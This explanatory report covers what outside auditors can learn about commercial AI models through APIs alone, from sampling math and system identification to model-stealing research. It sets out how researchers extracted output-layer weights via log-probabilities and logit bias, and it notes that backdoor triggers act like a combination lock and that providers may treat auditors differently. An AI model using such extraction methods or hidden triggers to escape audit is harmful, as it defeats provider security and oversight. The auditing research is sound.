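# What external auditors can and cannot verify about an AI model through its API alone

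## What does an auditor see through an API?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the company's servers run the model and return text. In an external audit, someone outside the company examines this product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that outside auditors of leading models have mostly had to work through the same channel as customers, and argues that a rigorous audit needs more access than that.

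How far API access suffices depends on what the auditor wants to know. A customer who pays for a named model wants to be sure that this model wrote the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes how a provider can save money by answering a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. A researcher who repeats a study from last spring needs to know whether the system behind the old name still behaves as it did then. A regulator has to check a safety claim, for instance that a product will not help anyone make a nerve agent. Such a claim covers prompts that nobody has written yet. Some rules already rely on audits; Casper and colleagues mention New York City's requirement of bias audits for automated hiring tools.

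### The path of one request

Suppose an auditor sends the prompt "Name a primary colour in one word." Several pieces of software sit between the prompt and the reply. The order given here is typical, but providers vary it.

A request first passes through an input filter, which is a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that check both inputs and outputs for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The API treats a blocked request as successful rather than returning a technical error. In Anthropic's sample response, the answer is empty, the stop reason is "refusal", and a category field names the policy area. The stop reason is the same when the model itself declines, but the category field shows which classifier, if any, intervened.

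The colour prompt passes the filters. The provider may then put a system prompt in front of it, a block of standing instructions that the auditor does not see. A router then decides which model or server handles the request. Providers sometimes document this routing. For example, when the filters block a request to Claude Fable, Anthropic may pass it to an older model, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.

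The model itself works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position in the text it computes one number per token in its vocabulary, the logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. A formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a positive number, the temperature, then the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

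where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At temperature 0.5 the division doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, with a sum of 62.99.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
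| red | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| blue | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the most likely token. Near zero, "red" would come up almost every time, unless two tokens tied for the highest logit, in which case they would split the probability equally.

The serving software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. Before drawing, it may discard unlikely tokens by keeping only the k most likely (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). Many current models also generate a long stretch of reasoning tokens before the answer. Finally, an output filter checks the model's text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that on recent Claude models, a classifier can cut off an answer that has already begun to arrive.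 In this example, the auditor receives the answer "Red."

### The deployed system and the model

The same weights produced both columns of probabilities in the table. An auditor who compared answers from the two settings would find a real difference, but would be wrong to conclude that the provider had swapped the model. An auditor is therefore testing the whole deployed system, which includes everything that shapes the API's answers: weights, numerical precision, system prompt, filters, router, sampling settings and serving software. Because the auditor can't query the weights alone, any conclusion about them requires an assumption about the other parts, and separating the parts from outside is difficult.

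The other parts do change in practice. In 2025, altered system prompts for the chatbot Grok reached the public in three incidents, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The paper lists possible causes of change ranging from fine-tuning (further training) and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to reduce costs) to the type of processor and its software version.

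This is awkward for the researcher because a model's name does not identify one fixed system. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug that had degraded the model's understanding of images. The name stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. A team that tested GPT-6 Luna on images on September 23 and another that did so on September 30 would have tested different systems. OpenAI also has names that are meant to change versions, such as chat-latest, which it pointed at a new version in August, October and November.

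Evaluators have begun to adapt their tools to model switching. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a program for running tests on models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes a feature that records which model produced each answer when a Claude filter blocks a request and another model takes over. Without that record, a score for one model could include answers from two. But the feature relies on the provider to label the switch, so it can't help a customer who suspects the provider of hiding one.

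### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Software testers have long described levels of access as black-box, grey-box and white-box, and Casper and colleagues apply these terms to AI. With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the text that comes back. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. How much it shows varies, but at a commercial API it usually means log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the softmax gave to the most likely tokens. With white-box access, the auditor has the whole model and can inspect its weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers of a computation), run it at will and train it further. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents about how a company built and deployed a system.

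In the colour example at temperature 1, a grey-box auditor reads the log-probabilities −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 from a single response. These are the logits shifted by a constant, so one query reveals the exact differences between the three tokens' logits. A black-box auditor sees only "Red." To estimate its probability, which is 0.665, the auditor has to send the prompt repeatedly, and after 100 repetitions the estimate is still uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction. A white-box auditor can read the logits for any prompt and calculate the probabilities at every temperature without sampling.

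### What the main APIs return

The newest models offer less numerical output than textbook accounts suggest. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log-probabilities, according to the company's changelog. For requests with a "reasoning effort" other than "none", OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", so an auditor can get grey-box access to them, but only with reasoning switched off. All three reason at medium effort by default, so the log-probabilities describe a configuration that customers must specifically request. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the successors released in November, reject "none" altogether, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. If the same rule applies to them, auditors cannot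 get log-probabilities from them this way.

Anthropic also restricts the sampling controls. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, resells the preceding version, and its page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the exact limits: temperature 1.0 or unset, top-p 0.99 or unset, and no top-k. An auditor of such a model cannot lower the temperature to make the answers more repeatable. Across the market, Chauvin and colleagues found log-probabilities on only a fraction of public endpoints (an endpoint is one address at which one provider serves a named model).

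A seed, which is a number that fixes the random draws, would help with the randomness because the same request should then give the same answer twice. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 does not mention a seed, and even if one were available, an auditor would have to trust the endpoint to apply it. The test in *API-TAIL* uses neither seeds nor log-probabilities from the endpoint, and it does not assume that the endpoint applies the sampling settings in a request.

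Auditors usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. OpenAI introduced hidden reasoning tokens with its o1 models in September 2024, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out that customers paid for these tokens without seeing them. OpenAI still charges for the raw reasoning without returning it, though it offers a summary on request. Anthropic has no setting that returns it either, and recent Claude models return a summary only if the developer asks for one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries, which matters to anyone who would use them as evidence. Some other models do output their reasoning tokens, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, includes them in the response by default.

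The auditor can still see token counts. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and bills them as output. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning and warns that the billed count will not match the visible text. The customer therefore cannot check the bill by counting words and has to rely on the provider's count. Log-probabilities are also reported by the provider, but the auditor can partly check them by repeating the query, since a token with a reported probability of 0.665 should appear in about two thirds of the answers.

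### Comparing two sets of answers

Because the answers are random, an auditor has to ask whether chance could explain a difference between two batches. A statistical test is a rule, fixed beforehand, for deciding from a batch of answers whether to flag the system. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a system that is as claimed, and its power is the probability that it flags one that is not.

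Suppose the researcher knows from earlier work that the colour prompt yields "red" with probability 0.665, and suspects that the provider has since lowered the temperature to 0.5. The researcher sends the prompt 20 times and flags the endpoint if "red" comes back at least 17 times. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance in about 6% of tests, which is the false-alarm rate. If the temperature is now 0.5, it happens in about 73% of tests, which is the power. Raising the threshold to 18 lowers the false-alarm rate to about 2%, but also lowers the power to 49%. Improving both requires more queries. With 100 queries and a threshold of 78, the false-alarm rate is about 1% and the power about 99%.

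A test's power depends on the alternative it is meant to detect. The same 20 queries would have little chance of detecting a drop in temperature from 1 to 0.95, so the lack of a flag would be no evidence against such a drop. What a flag means also depends on the auditor. The researcher learns that the conditions of the old study no longer hold, which is useful. The regulator learns how the system answers one question about colours. The customer may learn nothing of interest, because honest providers choose their own temperatures, cutoffs and default system prompts, and *API-TAIL* points out that they usually don't document them. "This endpoint serves model M" is therefore a composite null hypothesis, a claim that many legitimate configurations satisfy, and a test that is fair to providers must not flag any of them.

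It helps to have a measure of how different two systems are on a given prompt, whatever test the auditor uses. Total variation distance is the usual one. For answer distributions P and Q it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

For the two temperatures, the differences are 0.202, 0.127 and 0.074, and half their sum, the total variation distance, is 0.20. This distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. With a single query, the power of a test can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. Flagging the endpoint whenever the one answer is "red" reaches this limit, with a power of 0.867 and a false-alarm rate of 0.665. This test is useless by itself, so auditors repeat their queries. At worst, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so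 half the distance can require four times as many.

An auditor cannot estimate the distance between two systems' distributions of long answers by simple counting, because an answer of a few hundred words will almost never occur twice. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare only the first token. This method can miss differences that appear later in the text, but any difference between the distributions of first tokens is also a difference between the distributions of whole answers. If the distributions of whole answers to a prompt are identical, repeating that prompt cannot distinguish the systems. The auditor then has to find another prompt on which they differ, and there may be none.

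## When can queries settle a question about a black box?

Two deployed systems can give the same answer to every prompt and still differ internally. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, in system identification, which infers how a system works from its inputs and outputs. For example, an engineer might vary a furnace's power, record the temperature, and look for equations that reproduce the measurements. The field has exact terms for what such an experiment can settle, and most of them apply to API audits.

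The engineer starts by choosing a model class, the set of systems considered possible before testing. For the furnace this might be all linear equations with two internal variables. For an API it might be a list of named models. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses a list of 94 models, for which an earlier census had collected one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a fruit". With forty answers from an endpoint, it identifies the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for a random guess. That figure applies only to endpoints that serve one of the 94, because every name on the list is wrong for any other model.

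Two systems are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution of outputs for every permitted input. A property is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent systems in the model class, so that enough queries could settle it. Suppose an endpoint keeps recommending the provider's own products. The provider may have written this into the system prompt or trained it into the weights. If the model class contains a system of each kind and the two are observationally equivalent, queries can establish the habit but not its origin. An auditor with good reason to rule out special training can drop the systems trained to favor those products from the class, which makes the origin identifiable without further queries.

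### Different equations, same outputs

The textbook case of non-identifiability is a linear system with a hidden state. At each step t the system takes in a number u_t, updates a list of internal numbers x_t (the state) and puts out a number y_t:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,  y_t = C x_t,

where A, B and C are fixed matrices. Now take any invertible matrix T (no relation to the temperature) and describe the state in new coordinates, z_t = T x_t. Substituting x_t = T⁻¹ z_t gives

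z_{t+1} = (T A T⁻¹) z_t + (T B) u_t,  y_t = (C T⁻¹) z_t.

The two systems have different matrices but produce the same outputs. If both start at rest and receive a single pulse of size 1, the first outputs C A^(k−1) B after k steps. The second outputs C T⁻¹ (T A T⁻¹)^(k−1) T B, which simplifies to the same expression because every T⁻¹ is next to a T and cancels. A linear system's response to a pulse determines its response to every other input, so no input can distinguish the two.

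Here is a case with two internal numbers. In the first system they follow

x₁ → 0.5 x₁ + u,  x₂ → 0.25 x₂ + u,  with output x₁ + x₂.

Take T with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂. The second system is then

z₁ → 0.5 z₁ − 0.25 z₂ + 2u,  z₂ → 0.25 z₂ + u,  with output z₁.

| Steps after the pulse | x₁ | x₂ | Output of first system | z₁ | z₂ | Output of second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
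| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |

In the first system, the two numbers evolve separately and the output combines them. In the second, z₂ feeds into z₁, and the output contains only z₁. An engineer therefore cannot determine by experiment whether one part of the system influences the other. The decay rates 0.5 and 0.25, however, are identifiable among two-state systems because they are the eigenvalues of A, which a change of coordinates preserves. If the engineer also admits three-state systems, a third number could decay at any rate without affecting the output, so the complete list of decay rates is no longer identifiable. Queries can recover the last layer of some language models, but likewise only up to a change of coordinates.

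The engineer can remove the ambiguity by convention, for instance by considering only systems in which the internal numbers evolve separately and the output is their plain sum. Exactly one set of numbers then fits the data, apart from the order of the two states. This uniqueness comes from the convention, so it is not evidence that the real system has two separate parts. More generally, *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, by Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, defines a parametrised model as identifiable if no two parameter values give the same model. Whether a model meets this definition depends on the engineer's choice of equations, not on the true system.

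### Informative queries

An experiment with poorly chosen inputs can fail to determine even an identifiable property. Bazanella and colleagues therefore define a separate condition for the data, calling an experiment informative with respect to a model class if no two different models in the class make the same predictions on its data.

If the engineer holds the input at 1, the output of the two-state system above settles at about 3.33. So does the output of a simpler system with one internal number, x → 0.5 x + u, and output 1.67 x. Holding the input at 1 for longer would not distinguish the two systems. If the engineer alternates the input between 1 and −1, the output swings to about ±1.47 in the two-state system and ±1.11 in the simpler one.

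Engineers measure this kind of variety by persistence of excitation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) defines an input signal as persistently exciting of order n if no fixed set of weights, not all zero, makes the weighted sum of n successive values always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because subtracting each value from the next gives zero. A constant plus an alternating signal has order 2, because each value equals the one two steps earlier. For linear systems, the order should be at least the number of parameters to estimate. The input-output behaviour of a two-state system has four parameters, so the alternating test, which separated two particular candidates, could not single out one system among all those with two states. A random sequence of inputs could, because it is persistently exciting of every order. If the outputs are noisy,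 it still could, but the estimates converge more slowly and the engineer needs a longer record.

Nobody has a comparable order for prompts, but the definition of an informative experiment carries over directly. A prompt is informative if the systems in the model class answer it differently. Repeating the colour question ten thousand times would measure one distribution very precisely but would not show whether the provider has retrained the model on medical advice. *Forty Questions* notes that many models favour the same answers to one-word questions. A single such question therefore separates few models, which is why the method needs dozens.

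Records of ordinary use can also be uninformative. A controller that keeps a plant near one setting produces data only from that setting, and a log of customer-service chats is limited in the same way. But an auditor need not vary everything. Bazanella and colleagues showed that, contrary to a leading expert's conjecture, systems with several inputs under feedback control don't need all of them to vary. They also showed that the system's own noise can be enough if the controller is sufficiently complex.

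### Machines with buttons

Language models take in discrete symbols, so the theory of finite state machines is in some ways closer to an API audit than the furnace is. Such a machine has a finite number of states, and each input moves it to a next state and produces an output.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. Someone presses the buttons for an hour, and button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states would do this, but so would a larger machine that behaves differently only after four presses of 1 in a row, if that sequence was never tried. Trying it would distinguish these two machines, but would not rule out one that behaves differently only after five presses. Vaandrager gives the general argument in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*. If the longest test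 in a finite set has n inputs, a machine that matches the specification for n inputs and departs from it afterwards will pass every test.

None of these machines is observationally equivalent to the simple one, since a long enough test distinguishes each of them from it. A tester can prove that a deviation exists by finding one, but however long a test runs without finding any, it may have stopped too early.

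Queries can settle the question if the box has a reset button and a known limit on its number of states. If it has at most K states, every reachable state is fewer than K presses from the start, so trying all sequences of K presses visits every one. Sequences of 2K − 1 presses are long enough to tell apart any two machines of this size that behave differently. With two buttons and K = 10, there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, such sequences. With K = 30, there are more than 10¹⁷.

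Better planning cannot always avoid such numbers. Edward Moore, who founded the theory of these experiments in 1956, gave the example of a combination lock. The machine has n states in a row. In each state, one of the d possible inputs moves it forward, and any other input sends it back to the start. Only the last state produces a different output. Yannakakis explains in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* that a tester who knows everything except the combination may still have to try d^(n−1) sequences. With ten possible inputs and thirteen states, that is 10¹² sequences. Failed attempts all look the same, so they give no hint about the right one. A backdoor in a language model can work like such a lock, with a particular trigger as the combination.

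### Checking a box against a specification

The task is easier for a tester who has a complete description of the correct machine and only wants to know whether the box matches it. Computer scientists call this conformance testing. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, list the usual assumptions:

- Every state of the specified machine is reachable from every other.
- The specified machine has no two equivalent states.
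- The box does not change during the test and accepts the same inputs as the specified machine.
- The box has no more states than the specified machine.

If the box also has a reliable reset, the length of a sufficient test grows only as pn³ for p inputs and n states. That is about 22,000 for ten inputs and thirteen states, whereas finding the combination of an unknown lock of the same size could take 10¹² attempts. If the box reports its current state on request, the tester only has to go through every transition once, checking the state along the way.

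The assumption about the number of states can be relaxed by running more tests. Vasilevskii and Chow independently proved that for any specification and any number k, there is a finite set of tests that is complete for boxes with at most k more states than the specification, meaning that such a box passes all the tests if and only if it conforms. Each test in their construction has three parts: a sequence that leads to some state of the specification, then any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, then a sequence whose outputs show which state the box has reached.

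Vaandrager works through a machine with three states and inputs a and b. The empty sequence, a and b each lead to a different state. Input aa then tells the states apart because it produces the outputs 01, 10 and 00 respectively. With no extra states allowed (k = 0), the construction yields seven sequences. Three are beginnings of others, which leaves four tests: aaaa, abaa, baaa and bbaa. One example of a faulty machine, with a single wrong transition, fails abaa. Each extra state multiplies the number of sequences by roughly the number of inputs, so the same example needs up to 12,285 sequences for k = 10 and about 12.6 million for k = 20.

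In an API audit, a trusted copy of the model can serve as the specification, and a fresh request serves as the reset if the endpoint keeps no memory between requests. The number k then stands for whatever the provider may have added, such as a rule that applies only to certain questions. The auditor has to assume a value for k because the queries cannot establish one.

### Testable properties

Many audits do not need the whole machine. They ask whether a system has one property, and Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out what that requires for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A score function s assigns to each classifier h in the model class H a number from 0 (the property is absent) to 1. The property is testable if, for any h₁ and h₂ in H,

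h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every input x implies s(h₁) = s(h₂).

This definition of identifiability assumes that the system gives a fixed answer to each query. For a language model, the distribution of answers to x replaces h(x). Some properties that matter to regulators do not meet the definition because they concern a model's history. Two training procedures can produce the same classifier, so an auditor may be unable to tell from its answers whether the developer deleted someone's data. Yadav and colleagues leave data deletion and privacy out of their framework because these are properties of the learning algorithm.

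One example of a testable property is feature sensitivity, such as whether an applicant's postcode can change a classifier's decision to approve or reject a loan. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. The score is the fraction of all possible such pairs that receive different decisions. An (ε, δ)-auditor must report sensitivity with probability at least 1 − δ when the score exceeds ε, and must never report it when the score is 0. Either answer is allowed for scores between 0 and ε, because a finite number of queries can miss a sufficiently rare effect.

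Random testing meets this standard for every model class. If the postcode matters in more than 1% of pairs, 299 random pairs will include at least one such pair with 95% probability. If it matters in only one pair in a million, the auditor needs about three million pairs. Knowing the model class can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If it also returns, with each decision, the nearest input that would have received the opposite one, the auditor can tell from one query whether the postcode has any weight, because the difference between the two inputs is parallel to the weights. The reduction is smaller but still large for decision trees that reveal the path to each decision. On one set of income data, for a tree of depth 12, Yadav and colleagues' auditor needed 9 queries on average, while random testing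 needed 299.

In this framework, an auditor who can reconstruct the whole classifier in a certain number of queries can also audit it in that number, provided the score is computable. Auditing may take far fewer queries than reconstructing, since the auditor can stop once all remaining candidates agree on the property. This assumes the company answers truthfully, and queries alone cannot reveal whether it is answering the auditor from an entirely different model.

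### Three obstacles

An audit by queries can fail for reasons that call for different remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | Effect of more queries of the same kind | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is not identifiable | Whether one internal number influences the other | None | More access, or a justified assumption that shrinks the model class |
| The queries are not informative | A constant input to the furnace | None | Different inputs |
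| The cost is too high | The combination lock | Progress, but too slow | Richer outputs, or knowledge of the system's structure |

If there is no limit on how many states the button machine can have, no finite set of inputs is informative for the whole class of such machines. This is an extreme case of uninformative queries. With a limit, the question becomes how many queries are needed.

An auditor who has found no difference between an endpoint and a reference after a million prompts can't tell from the answers alone whether the two systems are equivalent, the prompts were poorly chosen, or the systems differ only on a long, specific input that the auditor is unlikely to guess. To decide, the auditor needs an argument about the model class, and such arguments are hard to find for language models.

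### How far the analogy holds

The theory works best for small classes. Four numbers describe the input-output behaviour of the two-state system, but a language model has billions of weights, and no auditor can put a useful bound on the number of states in a deployed system. Some theorists are therefore looking for a smaller class that still contains real models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a large table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a candidate next token. Each entry is the candidate token's logit after the combined text, with the logits shifted to average zero over the vocabulary. The model's logit rank is the smallest number d of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. A model with logit rank d is equivalent to a system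 whose state is d numbers, where each new token multiplies the state by a matrix and the softmax turns a linear function of the state into probabilities. This system is closely related to the linear system above and has the same freedom to change coordinates.

Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn any model that approximately fits this description, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length. The learned model's output distribution has a small total variation distance from the original's. A simplified version of the algorithm, tested on a tiny model of children's stories, produced readable but odd sentences.

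The theorem is far from applying to commercial models. It requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank. In OLMo2-1b, the real model that the paper measured, the error fell as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take a rank about a thousand times as high. The algorithm also needs the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, and an endpoint such as GPT-6 Astra returns none. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an algorithm that needs only random continuations of a chosen text, but it is for a class built around simpler statistical models, which Golowich and colleagues consider too limited to generate meaningful language. The combination lock is a problem here too, since part of a model's rank may come from sequences so rare that no algorithm will find them, according to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure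 of Language Models* (2025). A learner can therefore hope for a good approximation on typical text, which is less than a regulator needs for a claim about all prompts.

Few researchers have explicitly applied system identification to audits of language models. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It studies the related concept of observability, which is whether a system's outputs determine its hidden state. They do for a model without a hidden prompt, almost trivially, because the state is the text itself, but a hidden system prompt can prevent this. The experiment gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two older open models, one of 100 single-token hidden prompts and always took the most likely next token. Up to 35% of the hidden prompts in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B led to identical outputs, even over 100 tokens.

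Liu and colleagues used what is in effect informative input design. They optimised the user prompt to bring out differences between hidden prompts, which reduced the largest group of indistinguishable hidden prompts in GPT-2 to about 1% of those tested. However, the optimised prompt consisted of arbitrary numerical vectors, and an API customer can send only text. The result also covers only the most likely tokens. Two hidden prompts with the same most likely token can still give it different probabilities, which an auditor could detect by repeated sampling.

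Yannakakis treats testing a system that behaves randomly as a game between the tester and the system. If the system can be reliably reset and its random choices are not adversarial, repeating an input sequence that can expose a fault will reveal it with a probability that approaches 1. If the choices are adversarial, meaning they are whichever ones hide the fault, repetition may never reveal it. The tester then needs a strategy that works against every possible response, and for some machines no such strategy exists.

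Conformance testing also assumes that the black box stays the same during the test. A commercial endpoint comes with no such guarantee. An audit that spanned OpenAI's repair of GPT-6 Luna, for example, would have mixed answers from two systems. The auditor can run a shorter test, which allows fewer queries, or expand the model class to include systems that change during the test, which makes every other question harder to settle.

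A model or its provider may also react to being tested. A provider that recognises an auditor's account can give it special treatment, and is then better described as the opposing player in Yannakakis's game than as the indifferent one. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) points out that most methods for identifying a model by its answers assume a target that does not resist, but companies that release models anonymously may suppress the stylistic features these methods rely on. The paper's protocol therefore includes "cannot attribute" as a possible verdict.

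## How much of a model's internals can queries recover?

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes how researchers extracted a whole layer of weights from each of two commercial OpenAI models through the public API, for less than $20. Most of the API features they used are gone, but the geometry behind the attack still determines what anyone with access to log-probabilities can learn about a model.

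### The last layer

Before a language model picks a token, it condenses the prompt into a list of numbers x, the hidden state. The length d of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies x by a matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to produce the vector of logits, z = W x. The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, had widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Their logit vectors therefore lie in a subspace with only d dimensions, rather than 32,000.

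For example, a model might have a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1), which the auditor cannot see.

| Token | Row of W | Row of another matrix | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
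| D | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. For token A, that is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The logits for every further prompt are also a combination of those for prompts 1 and 2, because the hidden state has only two numbers. Only two logit vectors are therefore independent, however many the auditor collects. The number of independent vectors is the rank of the collection, and here it equals the width.

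Real logits contain rounding errors, so no vector is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each of several perpendicular directions. For the toy model they are 6.71, 5.48 and 0, and with rounding the last would be tiny instead of zero. The width is the number of singular values before the steepest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the drop appeared only after the researchers had sent more than 2,048 prompts. After that, more prompts did not increase the number of large singular values.

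The rank gives only a lower bound on the model's width. For GPT-2 Small, which has width 768, the method returned 757, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Queries cannot fully determine the matrix itself. In the toy table, the other matrix produces exactly the same logits as W if the hidden states change to (1, 1), (−2, 3) and (4, −1). More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix G, W G produces the same logits as W if each hidden state x becomes G⁻¹x. The extraction yields one matrix from this family, and no query can reveal which one the provider uses. The architecture of a transformer, the standard design for language models, restricts G to rotations and reflections, but Carlini and colleagues have an efficient algorithm only for recovering W up to an arbitrary invertible G. The hidden state is recoverable in the same limited sense.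 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that d log-probabilities, each measured against a reference token, are a linear transformation of the hidden state.

### From log-probabilities to weights

No production API returned raw logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and also let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which is useful for steering the output. The attack combined the two features. Let R be the most likely token and add a large bias B to some other token i, so that it enters the top five. Each log-probability is a logit minus a term common to all tokens, so subtraction removes that term:

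z_i − z_R = (log p_i − log p_R) − B.

Each query gives this difference for four tokens. Repeating the query across the vocabulary gives the complete logit vector for one prompt, up to a constant, and doing this for more than d prompts gives the matrix.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
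| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The width is cheaper to recover because it requires the logits of only slightly more than d tokens, rather than those of the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), a concurrent paper from another group, put the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,096.

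The output layer, W, is a small part of a model. In Llama 3 8B, W has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 525 million of the model's about 8 billion weights, or less than 7%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those are not linear. Someone who has W also can't predict the model's answer to a new prompt, since that requires the hidden state, which the other 93% of the weights compute.

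### After the API changes

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the typical commercial API reveals only the log-probability of the generated token and accepts no logit bias. GPT-6 Astra does not return that log-probability, but GPT-6.1 Terra does when reasoning is switched off.

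Ellis and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate the width from a single log-probability per answer, though it takes many queries. Without a logit bias, an auditor sees a token's log-probability only when the model produces that token. Their method, NightVision, therefore uses prompts after which no token is clearly the most likely, such as strings mixing Chinese characters, emoji and Braille, and raises the temperature to 2. It samples each of up to 20,000 prompts as many as a million times, keeps the tokens that came up for every retained prompt, and estimates the width from the drop in the spectrum of the resulting table.

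On 32 open models with at most 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. Estimation took a median of about 4 × 10¹¹ tokens per model, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the largest token budget was too small for the drop to appear at the true width, so the result was only a lower bound.

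NightVision also estimates the number of layers, from response times. For long prompts, the time to the first token is roughly

time = β × layers × (prompt length)² × width + α,

where β and α depend on the hardware and serving software. Ellis and colleagues fitted them on models of known size. For models with at least three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even with an accurate width. On a commercial endpoint the difficulty is more basic, because the slope of the timing curve reveals only the product of β and the number of layers. A shallow model on slow chips and a deep model on fast chips can have the same curve, so the depth is not identifiable unless the auditor knows something about the provider's hardware.

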